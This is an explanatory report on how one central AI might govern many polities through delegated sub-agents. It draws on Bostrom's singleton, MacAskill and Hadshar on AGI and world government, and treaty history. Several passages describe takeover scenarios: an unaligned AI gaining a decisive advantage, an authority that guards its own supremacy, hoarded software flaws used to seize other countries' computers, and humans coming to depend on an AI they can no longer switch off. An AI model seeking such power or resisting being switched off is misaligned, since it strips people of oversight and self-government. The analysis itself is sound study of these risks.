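# One AI governing many polities through delegated sub-agents

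## What it means for one AI to govern many polities

A world government run by artificial intelligence (AI) would have one AI system at its head and many AI agents under it. Each agent would govern a polity, which is a political community with its own institutions of government, such as a country, province, city or town. No such government exists. Writers on the long-term future have had a name for its central element, a single supreme authority over the world, since the early 2000s. More recently, computer scientists have begun to work out how one AI agent can delegate authority to another.

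### The singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. He wrote that the agency's powers would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

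The definition requires the agency to have both powers but not to use them. On a plain reading, an agency that never levied a tax would still be a singleton as long as it could levy one and nobody could stop it.

A singleton need not be an AI; it could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Bostrom also allowed cases with no government in the usual sense. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, those cultures together would count as the "agency". So would a moral code under which followers should favour one another, once enough people followed it to give the rest a selfish reason to join. Pablo's entry on the term for the Effective Altruism Forum gives a loose test that fits these cases: humanity forms a singleton if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent. Bostrom's list includes a superintelligent machine, provided that no other entity could threaten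 its existence or thwart its plans.

Bostrom calls world government only one type of singleton among many, and the values and the moral code are examples of others. He also says that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within its reach, because it would then have rivals at its own level.

Singletons can differ greatly in their internal organisation. Bostrom compares a singleton with a liberal democratic state, which contains many people and groups with their own goals. A machine in the top position might be almost undetectable in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions, such as security. *Singleton*, a LessWrong entry by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues, also allows for different forms of organisation inside a singleton but adds that they would have to keep within strict limits. Some later accounts leave out this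 variety. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), for instance, presents Bostrom's singleton as a centralised intelligence that dominates all decision-making, which his definition permits but does not require.

In Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. But he also warns that if a singleton went bad, the whole civilisation would go bad with it.

### Models, copies and agents

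An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that are learned in training and that a computer uses to produce text, predictions or decisions. An AI system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a user interface or a filter for harmful content. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes this distinction in its glossary. It defines an AI agent as an AI that makes plans, carries out tasks of many steps and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, and it lists delegating tasks to other agents as one of the actions involved.

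Because a model is a file, many computers can run it at the same time, and each running copy gets its own instructions and information. A copy in charge of a port and a copy in charge of a hospital would do different work but share every habit that training had put into the parameters. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls a large population of such copies a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", whose members finish weeks-long tasks without supervision and work with one another. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) takes up his phrase.

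The number of copies depends on computing power. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, multiplies three trends: cheaper hardware, growing investment and more efficient algorithms. Together these raise the effective supply of computing about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply the supply by ten billion, enough to run more copies than there are people for every copy that can run today. Ten years is a long extrapolation, and the report warns that more advanced models may each need far more computing. Even if the cost of a fixed workload fell only fourfold a year, a bill of a billion dollars would shrink to about $250,000 in six years. If anything like this holds, a shortage of computing power would not prevent ten thousand copies from governing ten thousand towns.

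*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in cognitive versatility and proficiency. There are competing definitions, and the choice among them affects which systems count as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a definition based on psychological testing requires parity across the whole range of mental abilities, so a system with vast knowledge but poor long-term memory does not qualify.

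Superintelligence lies beyond AGI. Genewein and colleagues informally describe it as a system more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organisations of humans. The comparison suits this subject because governments are such organisations. There is no agreed threshold for superintelligence. When Elon Musk declared in November 2026 that it had arrived, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that cars still could not drive themselves in all conditions, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*.

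On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers exactly the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, so even an ordinary chatbot is "super intelligence" in recent federal documents. This report uses the word in its stricter sense.

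The definition of a singleton doesn't require the authority at the top to have any particular level of intelligence. An AI of ordinary human ability could hold that position if it controlled enough weapons and computers. But the more capable the AI is than the people who try to oversee it, the harder they will find it to judge what it does.

### Delegation

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines AI delegation roughly as allocating tasks while also transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries. A minister delegates in this sense by letting a clerk grant building permits, not just draft them. A sub-agent here is an AI agent that receives such a transfer from the AI above it and governs one polity or handles one task on that AI's behalf. It will often be a copy of the same model as the AI above it.

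Engineers can attach limits to the transfer. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists several that software can check automatically:

- a condition, so that the authority holds only in one region, for example
- an expiry date
- a requirement that several principals approve (a principal is the party that delegates)
- a maximum depth, which fixes how many times agents may pass the authority on.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds a rule called containment for the whole chain of delegation. Each party may delegate only authority that it has itself. A sub-agent can then go wrong in two ways, which call for different remedies. A city's sub-agent that jails people without the power to do so has exceeded its authority. If it has full power over the buses but runs them badly, it has stayed within its authority but served its principal poorly.

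*Overlaying Governance* describes a chain of delegation that begins with a human, who delegates authority to an agent, which may then delegate part of it to another agent. In a world government under a central AI, no human would start the chain. The central AI would be the source of every sub-agent's mandate, and the limits on those mandates would bind the sub-agents but not the central AI.

### Three questions that people often run together

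The phrase "one AI running the world" seems to describe a single thing. It actually combines the answers to three questions:

- How many authorities stand at the top?
- How many AI systems do the work of government?
- How much do polities decide for themselves?

Answering any one of these questions leaves the other two open. A democratic world republic, for example, has one authority at the top, elected by its citizens, but its ministries might buy AI systems from a dozen companies or use none at all. Its constitution might leave schools and policing to the member states, or leave the states nothing to decide.

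Two hostile states could download the same open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can copy from the internet, and each use it to run its ministries and perhaps its army. The two governments might make the same mistakes, but they would still be separate authorities, and neither could give the other orders.

The reverse arrangement, in which one government relies on several AIs, already exists in a modest form. America.gov, the portal for federal services that the White House opened in September 2026, runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to MeriTalk. The portal answers questions about services and governs nobody, but the same arrangement could in principle extend to larger tasks.

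Another case is an AI that finds and stops forbidden weapons programmes anywhere in the world and does nothing else, while polities keep their own taxes, courts, schools and borders. Whether this AI is a singleton depends on what it *could* do. It fits Bostrom's definition, however little it does, if nobody can switch it off and it could take over other functions at will. But if states can vote to switch it off, it is their inspector, and the world still has many authorities at the top.

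Humans might also retain authority over a very powerful AI. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, considers what happens if the first project to build AGI gains an overwhelming lead. The project's governing board would by default keep ultimate authority over its AI systems, and could then become a de facto world government, with AI doing the work. This report instead considers a government in which the central AI's decisions are final.

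The number of agents does not determine the number of authorities. Government by many partly independent centres is called polycentric governance, and it is the main alternative to a single ruler. Earlier research cited in *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) found that fishers often formed one all-inclusive coalition when monitoring was cheap. In a fully decentralised setting without monitoring, they formed many more coalitions, which were much smaller. *The Delegation Dilemma* examines whether AI agents that act for people also set up competing centres when an existing one becomes unattractive.

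### An example with 10,101 agents

In a hypothetical arrangement, one central AI holds the highest authority and delegates to 100 national sub-agents, each governing one national polity. Each national sub-agent delegates to 100 local sub-agents, each governing one local polity. There are 10,101 agents in all, including 10,000 local sub-agents, and all are copies of one model. With about 8 billion people in the world, the average national polity would have 80 million inhabitants and the average local one 800,000, about the size of a large city. Authority passes from the central AI to any local polity in two steps. A limit of two levels of delegation would prevent local sub-agents from appointing their own deputies.

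The example has three versions, which differ in their reserved powers, meaning the matters that the central AI decides itself. In the minimal version, it reserves only security, which covers war, weapons and threats to its own position. The federal version adds matters that cross borders, such as epidemics, shared rivers and emissions. In the unitary version, the central AI reserves everything.

| Matter | Minimal | Federal | Unitary |
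|---|---|---|---|
| A secret weapons programme | Central AI | Central AI | Central AI |
| A dam on a river that two countries share | The two countries | Central AI | Central AI |
| A country's income tax | The country | The country | Central AI |
| A city's school timetable | The city | The city | Central AI |

Where the table gives a matter to a country or a city, the people there or their institutions set the aims and the sub-agent carries them out. In the minimal and federal versions, a national sub-agent therefore takes instructions from the central AI on reserved matters and from, for example, the national parliament on the rest. These instructions can conflict, as when a dispute over water becomes a security matter because one country threatens to bomb the other's dam.

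In the unitary version, the instructions come only from the central AI. It might let each local sub-agent set the school timetable, and the sub-agent might ask parents what they want. But the parents could not overrule the sub-agent, so the decision would not be the local polity's. Schools in a unitary city and a federal city might still look exactly alike to a visitor.

The central AI is equally strong in all three versions. Even in the minimal version it can defeat any challenger, so the versions differ in which decisions it chooses to make. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) specifies a different arrangement, "bounded" authority, in which human institutions can suspend or dissolve the AI's role.

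Any version of this government raises the questions of whether it would work and what the polities would lose if it did. For it to work, the central AI would have to make better joint decisions than separate states do, and its 10,100 sub-agents would have to carry them out faithfully. Even if it brought a country clean rivers and lasting peace, the people would still have reason to ask whether they governed themselves, because their country could neither refuse the AI's authority nor replace it.

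## How a single AI could come to hold the highest authority

A central AI could gain authority over states in three ways, even though states have their own armies, courts and tax offices and few governments give up power willingly. The builders of the first very powerful AI might gain such a technological lead that no state could resist them. States might agree by treaty to put an AI in charge. Governments might also hand one task after another to the same system until they could no longer govern without it.

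### A decisive technological lead

In January 2026, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, argued that the first project to build AGI could turn into a world government by default. Their text is the Forethought note on AGI and world government, which they describe as closer to work in progress than to a finished publication. The argument has four premises:

1. Alignment succeeds, which means that developers can make an AI pursue the aims they choose.
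2. The project's governing board controls the AI.
3. A large intelligence explosion turns AGI into superintelligence and gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination.
4. Nobody checks the project in time.

If all four hold, the project decides what happens to the world next. It could give power back, for example by releasing its models for anyone to use, but nobody could force it to.

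Whether alignment succeeds affects who would rule more than whether anyone would. If alignment failed and the explosion happened anyway, the AI would have the decisive advantage, and no board could direct it. MacAskill and Hadshar treat this as a separate scenario, but it is the more direct path to a central AI whose own decisions are final. If alignment succeeds, people may still command the AI. Their government would become rule by AI only if the board later made the AI's decisions final or came to routinely approve whatever the AI proposed.

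MacAskill and Hadshar expect the board to have control because somebody must write the AI's constitution, settle the cases it leaves unclear and approve amendments, and the board is the obvious candidate. Its control would extend to any later systems the AI builds. But they warn that in a private company this control might be only nominal, because the chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it or start ignoring it once AGI exists. A forum commenter, damc4, replied that governments have the same weakness, because elected officials have never had the chance to seize so much power so quickly.

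An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability that begins when AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues from growth rates that AI will probably fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that human researchers do 100 units of work a year and AI does one, and that human work grows by 4% a year while AI work grows twentyfold. Total research then rises by about 23% in the first year, fourfold in the second and sixteenfold in the third. The example works only if AI labour can replace human labour and the growth continues.

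MacAskill and Hadshar say the outcome depends on three unknowns: how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts, and how far the project can manage without outsiders such as chip suppliers. They think an intelligence explosion of some kind is likely, and that the evidence doesn't rule out one that is very fast, very long and very concentrated. This is a reason to take the scenario seriously, but it doesn't show that the scenario is likely.

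The project would also have to turn research into power. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that it might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly and disarm other powers without bloodshed, though they call these ideas speculative. Epoch AI researchers JS Denain and Anson Ho object that such predictions often rest solely on AI becoming more capable, without serious analysis of how hard the technology is to build, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts part of this point and predicts faster gains in mathematics and computer science than in drug development, where experiments are slow and expensive.

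A lead in software could turn into power sooner, since it needs no new factories. Epoch AI reported that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious security flaws in June 2026. That was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find such flaws on its own. A project seeking control of other countries' computers would keep the flaws it found secret.

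Whether anyone could stop the project depends partly on who runs it. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has far more force and can monitor it or take it over. But a government that takes over a company also gains its lead, so this check may only shift the risk from the company to the government. Other countries could threaten a state-led project with war, or cut off parts needed to make chips, until it shared its model. These threats would work less well against a coalition of states, which would have more force and fewer enemies, and might control the whole chip supply chain. Countries outside the coalition might still steal the model or attack the project before it was ready.

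Rival governments would have to act quickly, and so would the AI project's own board. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the last century's events happening ten times faster. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Under such time pressure, the board would have a strong reason to let its AI decide.

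### How concentrated AI capability is now

A project that was already years ahead would need only a small intelligence explosion to become unbeatable. The public evidence doesn't show any project with such a lead. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Another 17 models had taken first place by June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* presents this record as evidence both that GPT-4 was exceptional and that competition has since become fiercer.

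The seven-week figure understates how secure the lead is. Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference lies within the margin of error. It also counts a change when one of a company's models overtakes another. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so the company stayed in front for 194 days.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only a few months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI compared the best of each on every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found an average lag of four months, or six under a stricter definition of catching up. The earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap may have widened slightly.

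AI capability is more concentrated by country than by company. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States, while Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months and by as much as 14. If the American government merged the country's leading AI companies into one project, that project would start with a bigger lead over foreign rivals than any of those companies has over the others.

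Public scores can also fail to show a lead, because companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. For example, Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws before its public release.

These figures are evidence against the idea that a single leader dominates AI now, but seven weeks could contain far more progress if AI development suddenly accelerated. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes seven weeks worth about two points. If progress became ten times faster, seven weeks would be worth about 19 points, more than the top score now gains in a year. Rivals would speed up too, but only later, when they reached the same stage. Bostrom points out that an agency with a decisive lead could use its superior technology to stop others from catching up. Seven weeks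 might be enough for that if software sabotage worked, but far too short if the leader first had to build an army.

### An agreement among states

States could also create a central AI on purpose. They would first have to face a danger that none of them could handle alone, then sign a treaty giving a common body the power to act against it. Finally, they would have to put an AI in charge of that body and give up their right to overrule the AI or leave the treaty.

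Bostrom expects support for a singleton to grow if the world's coordination problems become more visible, and he thinks a catastrophe such as a war with weapons of mass destruction could speed this up. The League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, but they left their members sovereign, so they are precedents only for the first steps toward a single highest authority.

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, the political scientist Wendt (2003) explains why it is difficult to get countries to submit to a common power. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people should obey a state because life without one is so dangerous. Wendt, drawing on Gregory Kavka, replies that this is a reason to obey a state that already exists, but not to disarm before there is one. All countries might be safer under a common power, yet each would be at risk if it gave up its weapons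 and the others kept theirs. Nuclear deterrence adds to the difficulty, because a country that can destroy any attacker may prefer a tense stand-off to giving up its sovereignty, as the great powers did in the Cold War.

AI might ease countries' fear of disarming first if it helped them verify that the others were disarming too. Bostrom lists better surveillance and reliable lie detection among the technologies that could help a singleton form, and greater use of encryption among those that could make it harder. But the countries would also have to trust the AI. In his reply to MacAskill and Hadshar, damc4 asks who would choose the AI's goal and how anyone would ensure that it received that goal. A country that didn't know how to ensure this would be giving control of its army to whoever trained the model.

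The strongest countries would have the most to lose from a central AI. MacAskill and Hadshar doubt that a global democracy could govern an AGI project, because the United States would have to give up a lot of power. They prefer a coalition of democracies under a temporary agreement. An agreement that expires, or that members can leave, does not create a singleton, because the members keep the final say. A central AI would need a permanent treaty, and governments would have good reason to refuse one.

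### The trend towards larger states

Some writers think a single world authority, or singleton, will eventually form, by whatever route. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life that began on Earth will eventually form one. He considers this more likely true than not, partly because political units have grown over history, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international organisations.

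Wendt goes further and calls a world state inevitable. He guesses that it will take less than a hundred years, though his theory doesn't depend on the date. He describes two pressures. States that fear one another keep improving their weapons, which makes war more destructive and small states harder to defend. At the same time, people and groups struggle for recognition, by which he means that others accept them as independent subjects with rights. Together these pressures move the world through five stages:

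1. States treat one another as enemies.
2. They recognise one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars.
3. They settle disputes without violence.
4. They defend one another against aggressors.
5. They give up the right to use force on their own authority, and a world state enforces the peace.

Wendt thinks each stage before the last is unstable. Even in the fourth, a country could leave the common defence system, rearm and attack.

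Wendt cites an estimate by Robert Carneiro that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC. By 2003 it had fewer than 200. The number halved about every 260 years on average, and at that rate it would take roughly another 2,000 years to reach one. For Wendt's guess of a century to be right, his two pressures would have to work much faster than they have so far.

The main objection is that large political units also break up. The European colonial empires dissolved into dozens of countries, and the Soviet Union into fifteen. Wendt concedes that decolonisation raised the number of states in the twentieth century. He replies that conquered peoples break away when their rulers deny them recognition, so only a world state that recognises everyone as equal can last. But if break-ups only delay a world state, it is hard to see which one could count against the theory. Wendt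 admits that the available evidence may not be decisive. Shannon (2005) objected in *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project* that very little except death is beyond the power of human free will.

The trend may also be a poor guide to the final merger. Many earlier states united partly to resist an outside rival, and a world state would have no such rival.

Even a sound historical argument would support only a single authority, not an AI as that authority. Wendt's world state could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members. The members could keep national armies, and public deliberation could take the place of a single ruler. He thought a completed European Union, extended to the whole globe, would qualify as a world state.

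### Delegation one task at a time

The remaining route is gradual dependence, without conquest or a treaty. A finance ministry might ask an AI to draft its budget and have officials revise it. After some years of good drafts, the officials might approve them unread, and the ministry might stop hiring people who could write a budget themselves. Other ministries and countries might come to rely on the same system in this way. If its copies then began to settle disputes between those countries, one AI would be making decisions that bound them all, and switching it off would stop pension payments and power grids.

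Writers have discussed this path in less detail than the decisive lead. MacAskill and Hadshar list "society slowly goes off the rails" as one possible future, but they do not develop it.

Faster technological change would give governments a reason to delegate more to AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares the pace to living through the last century's changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Officials with so little time might let AI make decisions they would rather make themselves. The paper recommends removing bureaucratic obstacles to the use of advanced AI in government, which could improve decisions but would also make this kind of dependence easier. It also recommends keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties, within and across countries, which would work against reliance on a single AI.

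Governments could all depend on one model without creating a singleton, because each could still command its own copies. The copies would also have to start taking orders from a common centre. This could happen if governments gave the centre a limited job, such as settling border disputes, and its mandate then grew.

Competition among AI companies should make this less likely. A government that can choose among several good models, or run an open one on its own computers, does not have to accept orders from a supplier. But a government that no longer has its own records, or staff who know how to run its services while it replaces the system, could still be tied to one AI even if better ones were for sale.

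## What a single authority could coordinate that separate states cannot

The best reason to deliberately put one AI above all governments is that states often fail to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit them all. Each state gains most by free riding, which means benefiting from the others' efforts without contributing. An authority with power over all of them could prevent this.

### A game with 100 polities

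Suppose 100 polities share an ocean, and each can restrain its fishing fleet. A polity that does so gives up 1 unit of benefit, and every polity, including that one, gains 0.05. If only one polity restrains its fleet, it loses 0.95 overall. If all 100 do, each gains 5 and gives up 1, for a net gain of 4.

| Polities that restrain | Gain of each one that restrains | Gain of each one that does not |
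|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 99 | 3.95 | 4.95 |
| 100 | 4.00 | – |

Each polity is 0.95 better off if it keeps fishing, whatever the others do, so they all keep fishing and end up with nothing.

Some cooperation is possible without an enforcer. Suppose 21 of 100 polities agree to restrain their fleets only as long as all 21 do. Each member gives up 1 and receives 1.05, for a net gain of 0.05. If one left, the other 20 would only break even and would have no reason to continue, so the one that left would lose its gain too. But the 79 outsiders each gain 1.05 without restraining their fleets, and none of them wants to join. In total, the 100 polities gain 84 out of a possible 400.

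An enforcer can make restraint the cheaper choice by fining every polity that doesn't exercise it more than 0.95. If the enforcer catches only half of the offenders, the fine has to exceed 1.90. Once everyone complies, nobody pays the fine, and enforcement is worth having as long as it costs each polity less than 4.

This result depends on the enforcer knowing the payoffs. If each polity's restraint really gives every polity 0.005 instead of 0.05, universal restraint brings each one 0.5 at a cost of 1. Enforcing it would then leave every polity 0.5 worse off than if the enforcer had done nothing. Costs may also differ between polities. If ten poor polities live on fish and restraint costs each of them 6, they end up 1 worse off while the other 90 gain 4 each. The total gain is still 350, more than enough to compensate the ten, but somebody has to make the payments.

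The enforcer must also pursue the common gain, and nothing in the game ensures that it will. It could take 3.9 of each polity's gain of 4 as tax and still leave them all slightly better off than before. Or it could exempt one favourite from the requirement it enforces on the rest, and that polity would then gain 4.95.

### Where separate states might fail

Bostrom names four coordination problems that may have no solution as long as the world is divided among many independent powers. Arms races fit the fishing game well, since no country wants to be the only one to disarm. They are expensive even when no war follows. Bostrom writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that the world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads, and that eliminating all or most of them could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Both superpowers accepted that the danger was real, but decades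 of effort achieved only limited disarmament.

A race to colonise space could waste far more. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled colonists who settle at a star, build up resources and launch ships to found further colonies. Whoever reaches an empty star first keeps it, because property rights are hard to enforce against ships that travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Colonists who stay to enjoy a star fall behind, so eventually the fastest ones make up the whole frontier. At its leading edge, a colony launches so many ships on such dangerous journeys that on average only one survives to settle. A million ships tough enough to travel twice as far are worth as much there as a trillion ordinary ones.

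Bostrom cites Hanson's model as a prediction that, without a singleton, a race would burn up resources that everyone could have shared. However, the model also predicts vast unused resources behind the frontier. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe, adds that if ships can travel very long distances, settlement takes only a few generations, so evolution has less opportunity to select for the most wasteful colonists. A central AI on Earth would face the enforcement problem that Hanson describes. It could not catch a fast ship that had already left, so it would have to bind the colonists before departure, perhaps by sending a sub-agent with each ship.

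The next problem Bostrom discusses is extreme inequality. A state, a small group or even one person might achieve a breakthrough such as superintelligence and use it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. A singleton that already existed could share the benefits more fairly. But a central AI that grew out of one company's lead could do this only for later breakthroughs, because the first would already have given its owners, or the AI itself, power over everybody.

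Competition can also spread ways of life that nobody would choose. For example, if one country let its firms replace staff with digital minds that work without pause or leisure, other countries might have to copy it or fall behind, until most minds lived this way. Bostrom thinks a singleton could prevent this by changing which traits help people or organisations to multiply. It might, for instance, tax firms that allow no leisure so that they no longer outgrow the rest. Hanson (2003) similarly wrote in an email to a discussion list that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without unified control over the universe.

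The four cases differ in urgency. Arms races are happening now, while a race between interstellar colonists is a distant prospect. The full list shows how much a singleton might do, but only some of the cases could justify creating one soon.

### Technologies that might require global enforcement

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. A government could close every physics department, but the secret would still leak or someone abroad would rediscover it. If the government banned glass, pieces of it would still be lying around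 for a long time.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He calls the present condition "semi-anarchic" because states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

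If a new technology gave individuals the power to kill millions, every country would have to prevent attacks, because a failure in any one could be disastrous. If each of 100 polities independently had a 99% chance of preventing an attack, the chance that all of them succeeded would be only about 37%. At 99.9% each, it would be about 90%.

Bostrom illustrates the necessary policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. Officers review anything suspicious and may send a drone or a police unit, though a central AI would not need the officers. Bostrom estimates that his system would cost $140 per person per year, which is less than 1% of world output.

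In the minimal version of the 10,101-agent government, the central AI reserves only security, but Bostrom's scenario suggests that this power could be broad. To prevent anyone from building a simple weapon at home, the AI would have to monitor what people do there. It could also put cameras in classrooms without a polity's consent, even if the polity still set the school timetables.

Other black balls would call for less surveillance. If a new weapon gave an overwhelming advantage to whoever struck first, the authority would have to control states rather than their citizens. If global warming were several times worse than it is, the authority would have to make all states cut emissions, but it could punish polluters afterwards, because emissions take time to build up to dangerous levels. Central authority would not prevent some disasters. If a physics experiment had a hidden chance of destroying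 the planet, and the best calculations suggested that it was safe, a perfectly coordinated world would still run it.

One argument for creating an authority early is that there may be no time to create one in an emergency. International negotiations can take decades, but Bostrom warns that a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. He suggests that governments could build a surveillance system in advance and leave most of it unused, though he admits that even an idle system would make oppression more likely.

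Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom's argument is narrower than a case for world government, since he asks only for the capacity to settle disputes that could end in devastation. He notes that a single dominant superpower could in theory provide this capacity. His argument does not require the enforcer to be an AI, although AI would make monitoring much cheaper.

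### What treaties have achieved without a ruler

States have solved at least one global problem of this kind by treaty. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, do the same damage to the ozone layer wherever people release them, so each country had a reason to leave it to the others to give them up. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase them out. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that many people credit the protocol with preventing hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer.

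The protocol discouraged states from staying outside by restricting trade in the controlled substances between members and non-members. A change to the fishing game shows why this can work. Suppose members stop trading with outsiders, and a polity loses 0.02 for each partner it can no longer trade with. With 74 members, the next polity to join regains 74 partners and loses the other 25. It gains 0.98 from trade, slightly more than the 0.95 it gives up through restraint, so it joins, and the rest soon follow. Once all 100 are in, a polity that left would gain 0.95 but lose trade worth 1.98. The polities reach the full gain of 4 each with no ruler above them. With only 73 members, however, the next polity would still refuse, so somebody has to bring the treaty to 74 members first.

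In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, the economist Barrett (2009) attributed the Montreal Protocol's success to credible sanctions, well-designed compliance and enforcement mechanisms, and a clear goal. He found that it had done more to limit greenhouse gases than the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997. The OECD listed further innovations: a way to finance the change, a close link between scientific findings and the rules, and a procedure for tightening the controls over time. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol.

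Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the CFC emissions expected with and without cooperation and concluded that the agreement committed countries to more than they would have done anyway. Some economists have argued the opposite about environmental treaties in general, since nobody can force a sovereign state to sign. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory analysis, identifies the ten extra years that developing countries received under the agreement as a source of instability, and derives conditions under which payments and sanctions can keep cooperation stable.

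Climate change is harder to address by treaty than ozone depletion. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a treaty must make countries join as well as comply, but that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. It recommends separate, linked agreements for individual gases. Barrett later told Inside Climate News that the Paris climate agreement still fails to assure countries that the others will contribute. This is a failure of enforcement, but the Montreal Protocol is evidence that better treaty design could fix some of it without a single global authority.

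Trade sanctions work when other countries can see a breach and respond before it does serious harm. A country that secretly made CFCs for two years would do limited damage, and its neighbours could then stop trading with it. But a country that secretly built a decisive weapon might be beyond punishment by the time anyone noticed, and a laboratory that released a deadly virus could do irreversible damage in a day. Secret weapons and mass killing by individuals therefore make the strongest case for a single authority. Treaties have helped even here, and Bostrom gives them part of the credit for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons. AI inspectors might strengthen treaties without governing anyone.

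### Whether law weakens as government grows

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that reason calls for states to end war by merging into a growing state of many nations, which would eventually include all the peoples of the earth. Because states refuse to do this, he proposed a league that would protect its members' freedom but have no power to coerce them. He admitted that such a league would be in constant danger of war breaking out again.

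In the *First Supplement* to the essay, Kant explained why he thought even separate states were better than one power over all of them. He argued that laws always lose force as government expands, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", stifle the seeds of the good and finally collapse into anarchy. He wanted peace to rest on a balance between lively competitors rather than on the weakening of everyone.

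The claim about laws losing vigour is partly about administration, and an AI could solve much of that problem. An eighteenth-century emperor's orders took months to reach a distant province, where officials could ignore them or sell exemptions. In the 10,101-agent government, each city would have its own sub-agent, which could receive a new law within seconds and apply it to every case. Bostrom similarly warns against assuming that a singleton would be as rigid, unimaginative and inefficient as a large human bureaucracy, though some might be. Fast communication alone would not guarantee good local decisions, since a law might not suit every place it applies to.

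Better administration does not answer the charge of despotism. For Kant, a government without representation is despotic whatever its constitution. He also denied that the best-run state must have the best form of government. Rome had excellent emperors in Titus and Marcus Aurelius, but their successors were Domitian and Commodus. He argued that a good constitution would have excluded both heirs, because people knew early on that they were unfit. A central AI might govern well for a century and then become worse after an update or a change in its goals, and its good record would not show that anyone could stop it.

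An efficient AI might even make the despotism worse. Kant expected a universal monarchy to collapse because its laws would lose their force. If AI enforced those laws effectively everywhere, the monarchy might survive.

Kant's doubts about a world state are still widely shared. *World Government*, in the 2007 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that almost no one in the debates it covered endorsed a coercive, centralised world state, and described Wendt as something of an outlier.

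### The value of competition between governments

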